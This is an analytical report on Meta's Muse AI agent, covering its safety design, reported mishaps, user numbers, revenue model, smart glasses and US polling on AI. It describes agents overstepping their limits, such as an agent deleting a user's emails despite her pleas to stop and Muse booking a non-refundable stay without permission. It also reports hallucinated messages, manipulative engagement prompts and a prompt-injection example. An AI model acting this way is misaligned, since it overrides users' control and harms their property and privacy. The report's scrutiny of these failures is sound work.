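Meta's staff had good reason to be careful. Early in 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to her inbox. OpenClaw deleted all her emails while she pleaded with it to stop, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Building an Encrypted Chatbot After AI Agents Went Rogue*. In another case, an employee followed an AI agent's advice and exposed company and user data for about two hours to colleagues who weren't authorized to see it.

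Meta's employees had been using Muse since early 2026, and Sheasha admits that letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". He says most of the project's effort went into making it operate safely. Meta trained the model to recognise prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. A restaurant's web page, for instance, could contain invisible instructions to forward the user's emails. Meta's own teams attacked the system, and so did outside researchers in a private programme that paid them for finding flaws. At launch Meta opened that programme to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000.

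Most reassuringly, the design doesn't rely on the training having worked. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, written about an earlier version of the model, found that it, like many of its competitors, was susceptible to prompt injection when acting as an agent. Sheasha's team therefore assumed that Muse might be under attack at any time. They put the agent and its tools in a sealed part of the virtual machine and kept the more sensitive services outside it. Other models inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. If the hidden text on the restaurant's page did fool Muse, the Sentinel might still block the outgoing emails.

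But the Sentinel's job is harder when Muse does something that is allowed but that the user doesn't want. An email to a stranger can be theft or an ordinary reply, and telling them apart requires knowing what the user meant. Sheasha wrote that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", though he expected fewer mistakes and less damage.

### What users and testers found

Muse soon made mistakes. On 30 September, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* described a man who had asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. By his account, it agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer his home address. The buyer drove half an hour and left angry, without the keyboard, because Muse never told the seller that anyone had come. A security check could easily let Muse share the address, because giving it to a buyer is a normal step in selling something from home.

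The most serious evidence came from more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees, reported in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). One employee was discussing fishing weather with Muse when it added the balances of two bank accounts. He had never told it about any account, and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Other employees received messages about childcare they hadn't requested and orders they hadn't placed.

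Reuters could not establish whether Muse was leaking other people's data or inventing it. A member of Meta's superintelligence team told colleagues in early November that built-in prompts push Muse to engage users between sessions, and that it appeared to hallucinate messages in response (Constantin, 2026, *'An extreme privacy violation'*). Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said it had fixed many of the hallucinations. If Muse did invent the messages, nobody's bank details leaked in those cases, but an agent that invents bank balances is still too unreliable to be a good choice for paying bills.

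But hallucination can't explain everything. One employee found that Muse had read a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she did not recall giving it access. Reuters reproduced the result with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On an Android phone, Muse read messages through its access to notifications, which a Meta employee said was on by default. On a Mac, according to Constantin, it used accessibility features and screenshots instead, and on an iPhone the testers could not get it to read the messages.

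Meta had promised that people choose which apps Muse connects to. Muse may technically never have connected to Signal, since on Android it read the notifications Signal had sent to the phone. But the employee had still lost the choice that the promise seemed to give her. The protection around the virtual machine could do little to prevent this, because the message reached Muse through her own phone.

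Another employee wrote that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If that account is accurate, the approval step failed on a purchase, one of the two actions Meta specifically said it would cover. Most of these cases came from Muse's poor judgement or overly broad permissions. None involved a criminal breaking into a virtual machine, the danger Meta's design handles best.

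These posts are complaints, so they don't show how often Muse works properly. Someone would need to count failures across a representative sample of tasks to say whether Muse is more or less reliable than other agents. Siegler, who liked the keynote, found it easy to see how Muse could help people and thought distrust of Meta was the bigger obstacle.

### How many people use it

Estimates of Muse's audience rose quickly, although some were of users and others of downloads. The Information reported more than 500,000 users in the first week, and Zuckerberg spoke of "millions" on stage. TIME then reported 4 million users and more than 5 million downloads on 6 October. By 18 November downloads had passed 10 million, and Reuters described Muse as one of the fastest-growing apps on record.

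Muse's numbers are small compared with those of Meta's other products. Threads, Meta's rival to X, reached 100 million users in five days, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence*. That was 20 million a day, about 280 times Muse's rate in its first week. Muse's 10 million downloads equal about 0.3 percent of the roughly 3.5 billion people who use Meta's services every day.

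Neither comparison is quite fair. Threads opened in about 100 countries and let people sign up with an existing Instagram account, while Muse was new to most people, was open only to American adults, and asked for access to users' email. If each of the 10 million downloads came from a different American adult, about one adult in 27 had the app after ten weeks. That is a strong start, but nearly everyone Zuckerberg says the technology is for still didn't have it.

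The growth is also relevant to his August argument that mass adoption would be a sign of successful alignment. Downloads roughly doubled between early October and mid-November, after TIME had described the hourly files and other outlets had covered the keyboard sale. The most worrying posts were still private for almost all of that time. People may have weighed the problems and decided Muse was worth using anyway, or they may never have heard of them. In either case, its popularity is weak evidence of how well it serves them.

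### Who pays for Muse

Muse is free for most uses, with paid plans at $20 and $100 a month. On stage, Zuckerberg said that Meta's current plan was to take "a small fee" from purchases the agent helps to make, and that he did not intend to fund it through advertising. Siegler noted that the word "current" meant the plan could change.

A fee on purchases is probably better for users than advertising. An advertiser pays to influence people who may never benefit from what it sells, whereas Meta would collect this fee only when someone bought something. The user is supposed to approve the purchase and can often return it.

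But Meta earns the fee when users spend, and users are sometimes better off not spending. For someone who asks Muse about new running shoes, the best advice may be that the old pair will last until spring, and Meta earns nothing from that advice. The same problem arises if one restaurant takes bookings through a partner that pays Meta and a better one takes them only by phone. This incentive gives outsiders a good reason to test whether Muse steers users, though it doesn't prove that it does.

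Muse is also well equipped to persuade. TIME found that its instructions tell it to infer goals that users "have not said out loud" and to learn which prompts work on them. In one example, a user responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. Such knowledge could help someone who wants to exercise more, but it could equally help sell them things when they are tired. The prompts that push Muse to start conversations raise the same concern, because Meta makes more money when people talk to Muse often.

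The word "agent" can hide this conflict. A lawyer or estate agent usually has a legal duty to act in the client's interest. The privacy group EPIC's analysis *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* warns that people may wrongly assume an AI agent has one too. Users could rely more on such a legal duty, or on a published test of whether Muse favours paying partners, than on Zuckerberg's August promise to put their goals before Meta's.

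Judging by some rough arithmetic, the pressure to earn more from each user will probably grow. If the fee were 1 percent, a figure invented for this example, Muse would have to handle $100 billion of purchases a year to bring in $1 billion. With 10 million users, that would be $10,000 each. If one user in twenty took the $20-a-month plan, subscriptions would add $120 million a year. Both sums would rise with a larger audience, but they are tiny compared with what Meta is spending.

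### The size of the bet

In July, Meta expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $72 billion the year before. Even the lower figure is far more than the roughly $85 billion Reality Labs has lost since 2021. *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (Dina, 2026) reported that Meta's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell by 91 percent in the second quarter to $784 million. Revenue rose by 28 percent in the same period, so Meta's existing business was healthy, but capital spending was absorbing nearly all the cash that business produced.

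In Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a podcast interview published on 12 October, Zuckerberg described how the bet began. At the end of 2025, he said, Meta was about to write a cheque for "like $100 billion, $200 billion" although "We haven't seen the models yet". He asked Wang whether he was sure it would work. According to Dina, Wang answered that this was not clear at all. The interviewer, John Collison, co-founded Stripe, a Meta business partner whose Link service handles Muse's payments.

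The range is also very rough. Meta has not published a total for its future commitments that investors could compare with the range. Data centres can run Facebook's advertising as well as Muse, so not all of the sum was for Muse.

The interview marked the launch of Muse Wonder, the model that Meta said had caught up with ChatGPT and Claude. Its selling points were memory, coding and the ability to interpret images and video. Zuckerberg said Meta trains its models from start to finish to be good personal agents, and so puts extra effort into images and video, which people use heavily on its services. By then Meta's investment seemed to have succeeded technically, which was far from certain in July, when he told staff that work on agents had not sped up as he had expected. It will take longer to find out whether Meta earns the money back.

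Zuckerberg's willingness to spend so much under such uncertainty is relevant to his optimism about AI. Companies start new industries by making bold bets, and Meta's shareholders will bear most of the loss if this one fails. If a similar bet on safety failed, much of the loss would fall on people who had never agreed to it. A company that has already spent the money is also under more pressure to release what it has built.

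### From errands to superintelligence

Wang told Collison that his favourite use of Muse is having it find and buy obscure teas every week from farms in Taiwan and Japan. Zuckerberg's favourite is having it coach him in mixed martial arts. Muse watches him practise through cameras he put in his gym and corrects his balance and hip position between rounds. At first the advice took 30 seconds of a one-minute break, so he kept telling Muse to speed itself up. Muse wrote its own video-processing software for the coaching, and he never saw the code.

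The gym example is the best Zuckerberg has given for his claim that AI is for invention. He described what he wanted and got a new tool without programming anything. The tool also gives the kind of advice people pay a coach for, so it automates some work too. Both examples come from wealthy executives with a product to sell. They are weak evidence of what most people will do with an agent, and even weaker evidence of what will happen to employment.

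Muse's success at errands is almost irrelevant to the risk of misuse. An agent can book tables perfectly and still help someone design a pathogen, so developers have to test for misuse separately, as Meta does. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers chemical, biological and cybersecurity risks, and the company found that the original Muse Spark was very good at refusing dangerous requests in chemistry and biology. Those results are better evidence on misuse than customer satisfaction, though Meta produced them itself.

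Muse is more useful as evidence about loss of control, because its engineers designed it with that possibility in mind. Expecting a model to fail and building barriers it cannot override is good safety practice. But a barrier strong enough for today's Muse may not hold a much more capable system. OpenAI also believed its test environment was isolated before its models got out and broke into Hugging Face.

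Even a long run of harmless errands would leave room for disasters. Under a statistical rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* trials could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 3/*n*. If Muse completed 10 million tasks without a disaster, the chance of one could still be 3 in 10 million per task. If a billion people each gave it one task a day, that rate would mean up to 300 disasters a day. A longer record would lower the limit, but the rule works only if future tasks resemble past ones. People would give a superintelligent agent far more power than they give one that books tables.

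## The glasses, the headset and the Muse Charm

When Muse launched, people used it mainly by typing on a phone. At Connect, Zuckerberg presented devices that could send the agent pictures and sound throughout the day. They fit his promise to "put power in people's hands", but they also affect everyone the owner meets.

### What Meta announced and what it has released

| Device | Function | Sensors and controls | Starting price | Release |
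|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) | Photos, video, audio, voice assistant | 12-megapixel camera, six microphones | $449 | 23 September 2026 |
| Ray-Ban Meta Audio | Music, calls, voice assistant | Microphones, no camera | $349 | 13 October 2026, the date Meta announced |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | As above, plus a small display in one lens | 12-megapixel camera, microphones, muscle-sensing wristband | $799 at its 2025 launch | 30 September 2025; new features announced at Connect 2026 |
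| Meta VR Glasses | Virtual reality films, sport, games and office work | Eye-tracking camera, hand tracking, voice control | $1,300 | Spring 2027 |
| Muse Charm | The Muse agent without a phone | Two cameras, voice control, touchscreen | $299 | 3 December 2026 |

The VR Glasses are the only device in the table that Meta did not plan to release by the end of 2026.

The third-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses have the same camera as before in a slimmer frame, according to *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet* (Gangwar, 2026). The battery lasts up to nine hours, about an hour longer than the previous generation's, and the glasses cost $70 more than the previous generation did at launch. Bell (2026), in *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) review*, called them Meta's best AI glasses but thought the upgrades were too small for the price. Meta also announced a cheaper pair, the Meta Adventurer,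 which starts at $249.

The Display glasses gained better cycling and transit directions, as well as a hologram of the wearer for video calls. Their wristband picks up electrical signals from the muscles, so small finger movements can control the display.

The VR Glasses are the biggest change in hardware. They weigh about 100 grams, a fifth as much as the Quest 3 headset, and Huamani and Ortutay compared the difference to that between scuba and swimming goggles. Meta saved some of the weight by moving the battery, storage and computing into a puck connected by wire. *Meta VR Glasses are coming in spring 2027 with 5K viewing* (Takahashi, 2026) gives the same $1,300 price, well over twice what the Quest 3 cost at its 2023 launch. Meta promises more than 75 games and 100 live sports events, and wearers can use the glasses as a computer screen. People mostly do these things sitting down, so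 the VR Glasses compete more with televisions and monitors than with phones.

The Muse Charm has a 2-inch screen, its own 5G connection and up to 24 hours of battery life, according to GadgetBond's *Meta launches Muse Charm, a $299 pocket AI companion* (2026). The owner presses a button on the side and speaks, according to a MacRumors passage quoted in Tsai's *Muse Charm* (2026). *Meta's $299 Muse Charm AI Device Goes on Sale in the U.S* (Levytam, 2026) reported that the $299 price includes a year of Verizon service.

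### Why Zuckerberg expects wearables to replace phones

Zuckerberg has long predicted that wearable AI will replace the smartphone as the main way people use technology. In a July 2025 essay on personal superintelligence, he argued that glasses can give an assistant more context than a phone can. An assistant on a phone usually has only what its user types, says or photographs. Someone repairing a bicycle has to stop, wipe their hands, take a picture and describe the problem, whereas with glasses they could keep working and ask which bolt to loosen.

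Glasses would also let an agent offer help before being asked. Stern writes that Zuckerberg expects most people eventually to wear smart glasses with an agent "whispering in our ears". The martial arts coaching Zuckerberg gets from Muse, through cameras in his gym, is an early version of this. Glasses could provide that kind of help anywhere.

Meta has a commercial reason to want the same thing. Apple and Google control the software on nearly all smartphones, so they decide what Meta's apps can do there. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion in revenue the following year. Meta would set the rules on its own devices, which could make Muse more useful but would also remove a check on Meta. In a Reuters test, Muse could read Signal messages on an Android phone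 but not on an iPhone.

Meta says it has sold millions of pairs of its glasses and that sales more than tripled in a year. Its partner EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban, reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025. Phone makers sell about 1.2 billion phones a year, or roughly 170 for each of those pairs. If glasses sales kept tripling every year, they would overtake phone sales in 2030, but very few products grow that fast for that long.

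Even then, people might use glasses alongside their phones, as they do smartwatches. At its 2025 launch, the Display still had to connect to a phone, according to Thurrott's *Meta Announces New Ray-Ban Display AI Glasses With Neural Band*. So its success so far is better evidence of demand for a phone accessory than for a phone replacement.

The Charm is a better test of Zuckerberg's prediction because it works by itself. A similar product, the $699 AI pin from the start-up Humane, has already failed. Humane began selling it in 2024, with a monthly fee, and shut it down the next year after HP bought most of the company's technology. The Charm is much cheaper, has a proper screen and runs an agent that many people already use. But long messages and maps are hard to read on a 2-inch screen. Customers also have to ask their Muse agent to order the Charm (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse Charm is on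 sale now for $299*), so nearly all of its first buyers will already own a phone or computer.

### What the devices capture and where it goes

Suppose a woman wearing camera glasses asks what a poster in Italian says. The process is roughly this:

1. The glasses listen for a wake phrase, "Hey Meta", and detect it without sending the sound to Meta.
2. Once she has said it, the microphones record her question and the camera takes a picture.
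3. An app on her phone sends both to Meta's servers, where an AI model produces a translation.
4. Small speakers in the frame play the answer near her ears.

Most of the AI processing happens at Meta because a frame of about 50 grams has little room for a powerful processor or the battery to run it.

Under the policy it introduced in April 2025, Meta can store voice recordings that the glasses make after the wake phrase. It can keep them for up to a year and use them to improve its products. Owners can delete the recordings but can't opt out of storage. Ordinary photos and videos stay on the owner's phone unless the owner shares them with Meta, for example by asking the assistant about them.

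Meta's contractors may also see what people share. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Kenya, who labelled data to train Meta's AI, had seen people undressing and having sex in footage from the glasses. Meta replied that contractors sometimes review what people share with its assistant and that it filters the material to protect privacy, such as by blurring faces. Workers told the newspapers that the blurring sometimes failed. The encrypted processing Zuckerberg announced at Connect could prevent contractors from seeing such material, but only for the requests it covers.

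A wake phrase limits what the glasses send, but an agent that is supposed to notice things for its wearer needs much more. Before Connect, The Eastern Herald's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) described Meta's new AI features as designed for continuous sensing. Even one picture every ten seconds would be 3,240 in nine hours, most of them probably of nothing important. An agent could analyse the pictures on the glasses and discard them, or send them all to Meta. The wearer might get equally good reminders either way, but sending the pictures would give Meta a detailed record of the day.

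The Charm has to send requests to Meta too, since Muse runs in the company's cloud. Meta advertises the Charm for taking notes and setting reminders. Pressing a button makes it fairly clear when the owner wants help, which is an advantage over constant sensing. But notes it takes in a meeting may include what everyone else said.

The VR Glasses track where wearers look, which can reveal what interests them, sometimes before they have decided to act on it. Meta promised that its Quest Pro headset, released in 2022, would process images of the wearer's eyes on the device and then delete them. The same protection would matter more on the VR Glasses because wearers control the cursor with their eyes and so can't easily turn the tracking off.

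Stern spent much of her interview asking Zuckerberg about trust, because his vision requires giving Meta access to "an extraordinary amount of our personal lives". She had the impression that he was trying to reinvent the company again, this time with a focus on AI and a more intimate relationship with its users.

Zuckerberg did little to earn that trust when he sidestepped her question about whether privacy concerns had led Meta to make the camera-free glasses. He was probably right that they weren't a response to recent criticism, since new hardware takes more than a couple of months to develop. But European regulators had questioned the privacy of Meta's first camera glasses in 2021, so privacy could have been a reason even if development took years.

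### Bystanders

A person who buys Meta's glasses can weigh their usefulness against the loss of privacy, but bystanders don't get that choice. Bystanders also gain little from the agent, because it works for the wearer.

In October 2025 the University of San Francisco warned students about a man in Ray-Ban Meta glasses who had approached women with unwanted comments and might have been posting videos of them online. Meta's main safeguard against covert filming is the white recording light, and the glasses are supposed to refuse to record if the wearer covers it. That month, 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling the light for about $60 while leaving the camera working. Meta said the tampering broke its terms of service. The third-generation glasses have the same privacy controls as earlier models, according to Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses*.

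A few cases among millions of pairs don't show that most owners misuse their glasses. People can also film covertly with phones, and hidden cameras are cheap. But someone wearing the glasses can film just by looking at the subject, without the pointing that a phone usually requires. The number of known cases is a poor guide to the total because victims who never notice the camera can't report it.

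The glasses would become difficult to avoid long before most people owned them. If 1 in 100 people wore camera glasses, a train carriage with 100 random passengers would have at least one pair about 63 percent of the time. At 5 in 100, the chance would be above 99 percent. Most of those cameras would be off, but the other passengers would have to rely on a small light to know that.

In June, *Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems* (Pero, 2026) reported that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had suggested public opinion would settle what privacy people can expect around smart glasses. People dealt with camera phones partly this way, and most now know not to use one in a changing room. In July, *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* (Bell, 2026) described owners who were already changing their habits because of criticism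 online.

The Ray-Ban Meta Audio may be another result of social pressure. *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag* (Gangwar, 2026) presents the lack of a camera as an answer to that nickname. The Audio also weighs only 43 grams and plays up to 12 hours of sound on a charge, so people who never film have good reasons to choose it. But social pressure works best on owners who care what strangers think of them, and a man who secretly films women can still buy the model with a camera.

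Glasses without a camera still have microphones. About a dozen American states, including California, generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. In most others, including New York, one participant's consent is enough. A wearer could therefore legally record a dinner with friends in New York without telling them, whatever the glasses looked like.

Regulators have so far put more pressure on Meta than on wearers. In 2021 the Irish and Italian data protection authorities questioned whether the recording light on Meta's first glasses was noticeable enough. After the Swedish report in 2026, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office said it would write to Meta to ask how it was complying with data protection law. That mild step concerned what happened to footage after it reached Meta, so it would do little for someone who was filmed by a wearer and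 whose video was then posted online by that wearer.

Face recognition would increase the privacy risk. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a face search engine and other online tools, and could find strangers' names and sometimes their home addresses within minutes. Bosworth has said that Meta is exploring several uses for face recognition in its glasses, including helping people with impaired vision (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle claims that Facebook had collected people's facial data without their consent.

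### Benefits for disabled people

Blind people have one of the best reasons to want a camera on their glasses. The glasses' assistant can read a menu or a letter aloud, and through the app Be My Eyes the wearer can ask a sighted volunteer to look through the camera and help. A phone can do much of this, but holding one up is awkward with a cane in the other hand. In June 2026 Meta offered free glasses to every blind veteran in the United States (Anderson, 2026, *Every Blind Veteran In America Can Receive Meta Smart Glasses For Free*).

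Banning camera glasses, or making people ashamed to wear them, would therefore hurt some of the people who benefit most from them. The Audio model would be a poor substitute because it can't read anything. Face recognition could also help a blind person know which friend had just walked into the room. Meta could provide this without identifying strangers if the glasses recognised only people who had agreed to it.

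Zuckerberg also announced a feature that he said turns the glasses into an "FDA-cleared, over-the-counter hearing aid" for adults who feel they have mild to moderate hearing loss. Clearance usually means that the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, has found a device to be as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Meta planned to release the feature in the United States by the end of 2026, for $150 or as part of its Meta One subscription.

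If the feature works on the third-generation glasses, the total would be $599. EssilorLuxottica's hearing glasses, which the FDA cleared in 2025, launched at $1,100, and prescription hearing aids often cost several thousand dollars. Fewer than a third of Americans over 70 who could benefit from hearing aids have ever used them, according to the National Institutes of Health. Cheaper hearing aids that look like ordinary glasses could help many people put off by the price or appearance of existing ones. The glasses also would not need to send conversations to Meta, because they have to amplify speech themselves. Sending it to a distant server and back would delay the sound too much.

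## What the public thought about AI in 2026

Most Americans were uneasy about AI when Zuckerberg spoke, and more expected it to eliminate jobs than had two years earlier. Their general unease may no longer have been growing, though, because two of the longest-running polls had found about as much in 2023.

### Whether concern was growing

A change between two polls is informative only if the pollster asked the same question both times and the change is larger than chance would produce. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (*American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The margin for the difference between two surveys like this is about 2.5 points (√(1.8² + 1.8²)). For two surveys of around 1,000 people each, it is usually 4 to 6 points.

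The table compares Pew's results with those in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Answer given by US adults | Earlier | Later | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (Dec 2022) | 52% (Jul–Aug 2023) | +14 |
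| The same | 52% (Jul–Aug 2023) | 52% (Jun 2026) | 0 |
| Pew Research Center: AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% (Aug 2024) | 71% (Jun 2026) | +7 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023) | 31% (2025) | −9 |
| The same | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | +8 |
| Gallup: AI will reduce US jobs over 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) | +6 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (Apr 2025) | 55% (Mar 2026) | +11 |
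| The same | 55% (Mar 2026) | 53% (Sep 2026) | −2 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's impact on the US over 10 years will be negative | 41.9% (Feb–Mar 2026) | 39.5% (Jun–Jul 2026) | −2.4 |

Concern rose between 2025 and 2026 on two of these measures. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) took Quinnipiac's 11-point rise as a sign that Americans were turning against AI. But Gallup's increase only returned its figure to about its 2023 level, and Pew's figure has hardly changed since 2023. Quinnipiac's rise may also have been partly a rebound, because its comparison starts in April 2025, around the time of Gallup's low point.

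The summer's news seems to have had little effect on these broad judgements. Quinnipiac polled in March, before the OpenAI incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation, and again in September, after them. The two-point fall between the polls could easily be chance. Annenberg finished its second survey on 19 July, two days before OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so it could not have measured any reaction to that news. YouGov, however, reported a rapid rise in concern in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covered a poll from 18–21 September, just before the keynote.

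Although Pew's total was flat, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59 to 47 percent, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Results for one age group have wider margins of error than results for all adults, but Gallup found a similar shift among adults under 30. The share of that group who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30 to 47 percent in its surveys over the same three years.

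The largest recent change was in opposition to new data centres in people's own area, which rose from 49 to 61 percent between Annenberg's two surveys. This is unusually good evidence of a real shift because 1,241 people answered both surveys, and their answers moved by about as much. The rise is also bad news for Zuckerberg, who had asked in August for data centres to be built faster.

### Jobs

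Fear of job losses has the clearest upward trend. Pew found a seven-point rise since 2024, nearly three times the margin of error for such a difference, and Gallup also found a rise. Only 5 percent of Pew's respondents expected AI to lead to more jobs over the next 20 years. In his August essay, Zuckerberg had predicted that employment would grow if personal AI led the field.

People were less worried about their own work. In February and March, 29 percent of Annenberg's respondents feared they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI, and 41 percent did not. The rest were mostly not working, so about two in five workers were worried. These answers are compatible with the gloomier national forecasts, since AI could reduce the number of jobs without threatening those of most current workers.

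### Loss of control and extinction

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction from AI vary widely with the question. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. About two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). But when the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June whether AI was *likely* to make humanity extinct, 27 percent said yes.

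These results are consistent with one another. People can worry about an outcome they think is unlikely, which is why they insure their houses against fire. So the 73 percent figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans agree with Coxon.

Voters also gave this fear low priority. Just 6 percent of The Argument's respondents put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). That was before the OpenAI breach became public, and the figure may have risen since. Still, many people who believe AI could end humanity apparently don't let that affect how they vote.

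YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* has the longest comparison of views on extinction. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figure was 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have contributed to the rise among liberals, although many of them could have changed their minds before he took a position.

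Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose human misuse and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. The result is awkward for Zuckerberg because misuse is the danger that wide distribution of AI is most likely to increase, though he can fairly say that most people don't share the fear his essay answers least well, that of autonomous AI.

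### Misinformation and privacy

In Annenberg's summer survey, 51 percent expected AI to make online news and information less accurate over the next ten years, and 12 percent expected an improvement. Annenberg asked this only once, so the survey can't show whether opinion has changed. Still, 21 percent of adults had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot in the November midterm elections, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

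Annenberg's respondents were even more pessimistic about privacy, with about 69 percent expecting AI to damage personal privacy and data security. That was the worst result for any of the 13 areas the survey covered in 2026. Medical research was the main exception, with 57 percent expecting a benefit and 16 percent expecting harm. More people would probably have shared Zuckerberg's optimism if he had been presenting new drugs rather than glasses with cameras and an agent that reads people's email.

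### Speed, slowing down and regulation

The poll closest to the keynote began the day after it. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, questioned 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow reported that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast in the United States. That view was held by 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Another 8 percent of adults thought AI was developing too slowly.

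In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the figure at 63 percent. The two polls can't show whether opinion changed between them, because Pew worded its question differently and offered "not sure" as an answer, which 16 percent chose.

Many Americans also wanted AI development to slow down. When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 47 percent wanted them to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published five days before the keynote, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

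These answers don't settle the dispute between Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei over whether laboratories should slow down jointly or separately, because neither question covered who should decide. Gallup research from 2025 was more relevant, since majorities favoured companies working together on shared safety rules. But such rules need not limit the pace of development, and Amodei had not yet proposed such a limit at the time.

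In another Quinnipiac question, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed. Zuckerberg favours independent evaluators and oversight, so he could agree with part of this. Most respondents went further than he did by wanting the standards to be compulsory and accepting slower development.

Most people also wanted more regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent thought it had done too much. The 68 percent figure was 2.5 points higher than in the spring, within the margin of error. Even among Republicans, 58 percent said too little. In May, nearly eight in ten registered voters told Fox News that federal action was extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead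 of innovation*).

Zuckerberg's main argument against delaying releases, that foreign competitors would benefit, had less appeal. About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. AP-NORC did not make respondents choose between these goals, so they could rate all of them as important.

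### Trust in AI companies

Americans had little confidence in AI companies, which Zuckerberg thinks should be free to set their own pace. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24 percent had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45 percent had none. Gallup found that 27 percent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. That drop could be chance in a survey of ordinary size, but trust among adults under 30 fell further, from 30 to 20 percent.

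Many Americans doubted both companies and the government on AI. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reported that 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, and 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it. In AP-NORC's poll, 39 percent trusted neither political party to handle AI well. Still, the large majorities for compulsory standards suggest that many people would reasonably prefer a poor regulator to none. That weakens any argument Zuckerberg might make from these figures that people don't want politicians in charge of AI either.

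These questions covered AI companies as a group, including Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Meta. Zuckerberg was already unpopular before the AI campaign began. In early 2025, Pew found that about two-thirds of Americans viewed him unfavourably and a quarter favourably. People may dislike him for reasons unrelated to AI, such as his politics or Facebook's past, but his unpopularity made it harder for the campaign to win the public's trust.

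### Opinion outside the United States

Opinion may be more favourable to Zuckerberg outside the United States, where most users of Meta's services live. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) noted in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it. In Pew's 2025 survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34 percent across all 25 countries and 16 percent in South Korea.

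Pew did that work more than a year before the OpenAI incidents, so it can't show how people abroad reacted to them. In Britain at least, worry was growing by mid-September 2026, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Muse launched only in the US, so American opinion still mattered most for it at launch.

### Worry and daily use

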